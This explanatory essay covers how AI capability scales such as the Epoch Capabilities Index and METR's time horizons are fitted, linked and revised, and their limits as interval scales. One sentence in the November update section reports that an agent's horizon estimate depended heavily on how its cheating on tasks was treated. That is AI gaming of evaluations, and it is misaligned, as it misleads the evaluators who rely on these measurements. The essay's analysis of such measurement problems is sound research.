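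Errors in the same direction build up faster. If leaked anchors add 0.2 logits at every link, new agents will look 0.8 logits too strong after four links, and more anchors won't help if they leak at the same rate. Designers can avoid long chains by running the same few publicly downloadable models on every version. They can also reserve a small set of anchors for occasional use, so that versions several years apart share some tasks that have had little exposure.

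### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links entire benchmarks. Within one test, anchor tasks connect agents that took different versions. In the ECI, models that took several benchmarks connect the benchmarks to one another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, gives its equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as before. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to reproduce all the scores as closely as possible.

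Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. If other models took both this benchmark and a harder one, their scores can be used to place the harder one on the same scale. The index can therefore keep rising after a benchmark saturates. The same method could in principle link FrontierMath Tier 4 to *FrontierMath Erdős*, but GPT-6 Astra's scores of 97.6% and 3% are so close to 100% and 0% that they give little information about how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty.

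The index uses one number to describe a model's capability across all the benchmarks. This is a reasonable first approximation, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But a model that improves only at coding will get a higher index if many of the benchmarks test coding.

It also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once Epoch AI has adjusted for difficulty and slope. If a benchmark's last few problems need an entirely different skill, moving from 88% to 95% might take much more improvement than the curve implies.

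The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Lewis points out that GPT-5's index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. A model with an index of 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one with 100. Different versions of the index can also give different rates of progress. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and the versions differ, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show that progress has sped up.

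### METR's scale of human time

METR connects tasks through the time they take people. Its curve has the same form as the one in item response theory:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. The logarithm of h replaces ability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. For each agent, METR chooses the h and β that make its observed successes and failures most likely.

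For example, an agent with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes with a slope of 1 and about 17 minutes with a shallower slope of 0.7.

METR gives similar tasks less weight. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and attempts. It then plots many models' horizons against their release dates and works out how long the leading models' horizon takes to double.

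METR's method doesn't need anchors. Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from how agents perform on it, but METR bases difficulty on how long a person needs to complete it. METR can add a new task to the scale as soon as it has timed someone on the task or estimated that time, even if no old model ever attempts it.

Human completion time is an imperfect common scale because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for agents. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range close to its time horizon. It always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a new batch of two-hour tasks contains more of the kind that agents always solve, every agent's horizon will rise, even if METR has measured the human times perfectly.

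### Time Horizon 1.1

Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, was METR's first major renewal of its test suite. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition, the human completion time or both for another 53, leaving 102 unchanged. It also replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

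METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had old horizons. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been far behind the best models when they came out. The re-estimated horizons of older models mostly fell, while those of newer ones rose:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
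| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The renewal therefore widened the measured gap between older and newer models. GPT-5's horizon went from about 26 times as long as that of GPT-4 version 0314 to about 61 times as long, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

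The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so this isn't strong evidence that the long-term trend held after the change.

To find out whether the tasks or the software had caused the shifts, METR tested a few models with different combinations of the two. Three models have results for all four:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
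|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

Changing the software made hardly any difference on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old ones. METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. Its comparison is a good model for other designers, who need some runs that change only one thing when a renewal changes two at once.

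METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites share 155 tasks.

The renewal made estimates for the best models more precise. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. METR considers this gain in precision worth a small change in what the scale measures. The old and new doubling times are based on slightly different sets of tasks, so the drop from 165 days to 131 doesn't mean that progress sped up in January.

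### The March 2026 correction

A scale can also change when the tasks stay the same. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty for steep slopes. Analysts often use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one was a mistake that made every agent's curve too shallow. For a strong agent, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon. A shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the agent's horizon.

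Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12 hours. Because METR publishes its data and code, it could recalculate the old results without rerunning any agents.

Other choices about the curve can have even larger effects. METR tried counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though it now had more successes. The original curve was shallow partly because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, it could fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

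METR then compared several reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. A version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the calculation. This suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these calculations. This choice often leaves a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the suite used in March had no task longer than 30 hours. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes the related criticism that a model's horizon can jump if the model gets a few of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting.

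### The November 2026 update

By June, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could change more than twentyfold depending only on how METR treated cheating, partly because so few long tasks remained informative. According to second-hand accounts, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues has a maximum task length of 200 hours (five working weeks) and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months).

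If those figures are right, horizons are growing about tenfold a year, but the interval runs from about fivefold to fiftyfold. It also includes January's doubling times of 131 and 89 days (about 4.3 and 2.9 months). The update therefore confirms rapid growth on METR's tasks but doesn't show that growth has sped up or slowed down.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans should make it possible to add 200-hour tasks to a scale that used to end at 30 hours. But if METR overestimates the lengths of those tasks, the error will raise the newest models' time horizons and hardly affect those of older models, which fail nearly all of the added tasks. The trend would then look too steep.

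Models did worse on the update's judgement tasks than on coding. According to Newsroom America, the main question is how far progress on work that a program can check will carry over to work that is harder to verify. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models on coding and mathematics problems that a program can check. Such training is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success may be unclear or take months to confirm.

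Separate scales for coding tasks and tasks that require judgement would show whether the gap between agents' abilities in the two is growing, which a single scale wouldn't. Suppose an agent solves most 20-hour coding tasks but fails most two-hour tasks that require judgement. A single time horizon between two and 20 hours would understate its ability at coding and overstate its ability at judgement.

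### Equal steps on the scale

Claims that AI progress is speeding up require an interval scale, not just one that ranks models correctly. On an interval scale, one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius works this way for temperature, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

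Suppose four models released at six-month intervals have time horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. Progress is accelerating if we measure it in hours, because each gain is larger than the last, but it is steady if we measure it in doublings. The data don't show which description is right, because that depends on whether going from four hours to eight is a bigger improvement than going from one to two.

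Lewis shows that the first description can lead to a conclusion few people would accept. METR estimated 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of about 6.7 hours. If capability rose in proportion to hours, the three months of work between the two models would have advanced it more than all earlier work on AI.

The ECI avoids this result but has the same underlying problem. Its step sizes depend on the assumed curve, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark equal to one from 50% to 73%. Other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and give different step sizes. Lewis concedes that changing the curve makes little difference to the broad trend, and is more concerned about how people choose benchmarks.

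Designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models they expect to see next. If capability were levelling off but each new benchmark measured smaller differences than the last, the index could still rise steadily. The equation can separate changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores rank models but don't determine how far apart they are.

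This also weakens the argument that two scales must be right because they agree. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which almost exactly matches METR's January estimate of 131 days. But the rule came from models on METR's chart, so some agreement was inevitable. Lewis suggests that the acceleration seen on both scales in 2024 could come from the same measurement flaw.

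A related limitation, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that the three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. In these fields, programs can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. Progress may have sped up only for the kinds of work that are easiest to test.

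Lewis's criticism matters most for claims about the speed of progress. In November 2026, METR published a review of internal data from Anthropic, which found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement, so 1.9 would be too high if a point near the top represents less than one lower down. METR also warned that the index measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The interval covers only statistical error, so it doesn't account for either possibility.

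The scales are still useful despite Lewis's argument. A lead of 0.98 logits means higher odds of success on a particular kind of task, and a time horizon of 12 hours predicts which of METR's tasks an agent is likely to solve. A company deciding whether to give an agent a four-hour programming task can use that prediction without knowing whether capability has equal steps, though it does need to know whether its own tasks resemble METR's.

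### METR's horizon and OpenAI's internal tasks

Naam argues they don't, at least at AI companies. In his figures, the 80% horizons of agents at OpenAI and Google are less than one-thirtieth of those projected from the ECI. He also claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates suggests that this second claim depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, METR's formula turns the rates that OpenAI reported for March and October into these horizons:

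| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's horizon at 50% success grew almost as fast as METR's trend, but its horizon at 80% hardly grew, because the agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower. The calculation uses only two success rates for each month, and the 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest task in the data. But they fit Naam's finding of slow growth, which draws on more of OpenAI's data. Agents seem to be completing longer tasks more often without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

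OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, a problem that a fixed test doesn't have. The agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models (25%), so giving them more monitoring would raise the overall success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers may also give harder work to models they trust more, which would lower the rate.

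OpenAI's tasks are therefore more realistic than METR's, but they make a worse scale for measuring change because they have no anchors, the mix of tasks can shift every month, and the task lengths are estimates. OpenAI calls its own picture "still partial". Naam's comparison is better evidence of the size of the gap at one time than of how quickly it is growing.

A large gap is unsurprising given METR's own findings. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though both were growing at similar rates. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did much worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

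METR (2026) acknowledged in January that all the tasks then in its suite were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An agent with a three-year horizon on such tasks might be able to replace a person on a three-year project, or it might be able to work only with regular feedback from a manager, and the suite had no tasks that could distinguish these two cases.

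Naam accepts that the charts may be accurate for the benchmarks they use, and METR itself says a 12-hour horizon does not mean an AI agent can take over 12 hours of an employee's work.

A company could test the connection between the two scales more directly by having outside contractors do a random sample of its internal tasks under METR's conditions, then running the same agents on those tasks and METR's. If agents still had much shorter horizons on the internal tasks, the difference couldn't come from comparing contractors' times with experts' times. Repeating the test every six months with some of the same tasks would show whether the gap was growing.
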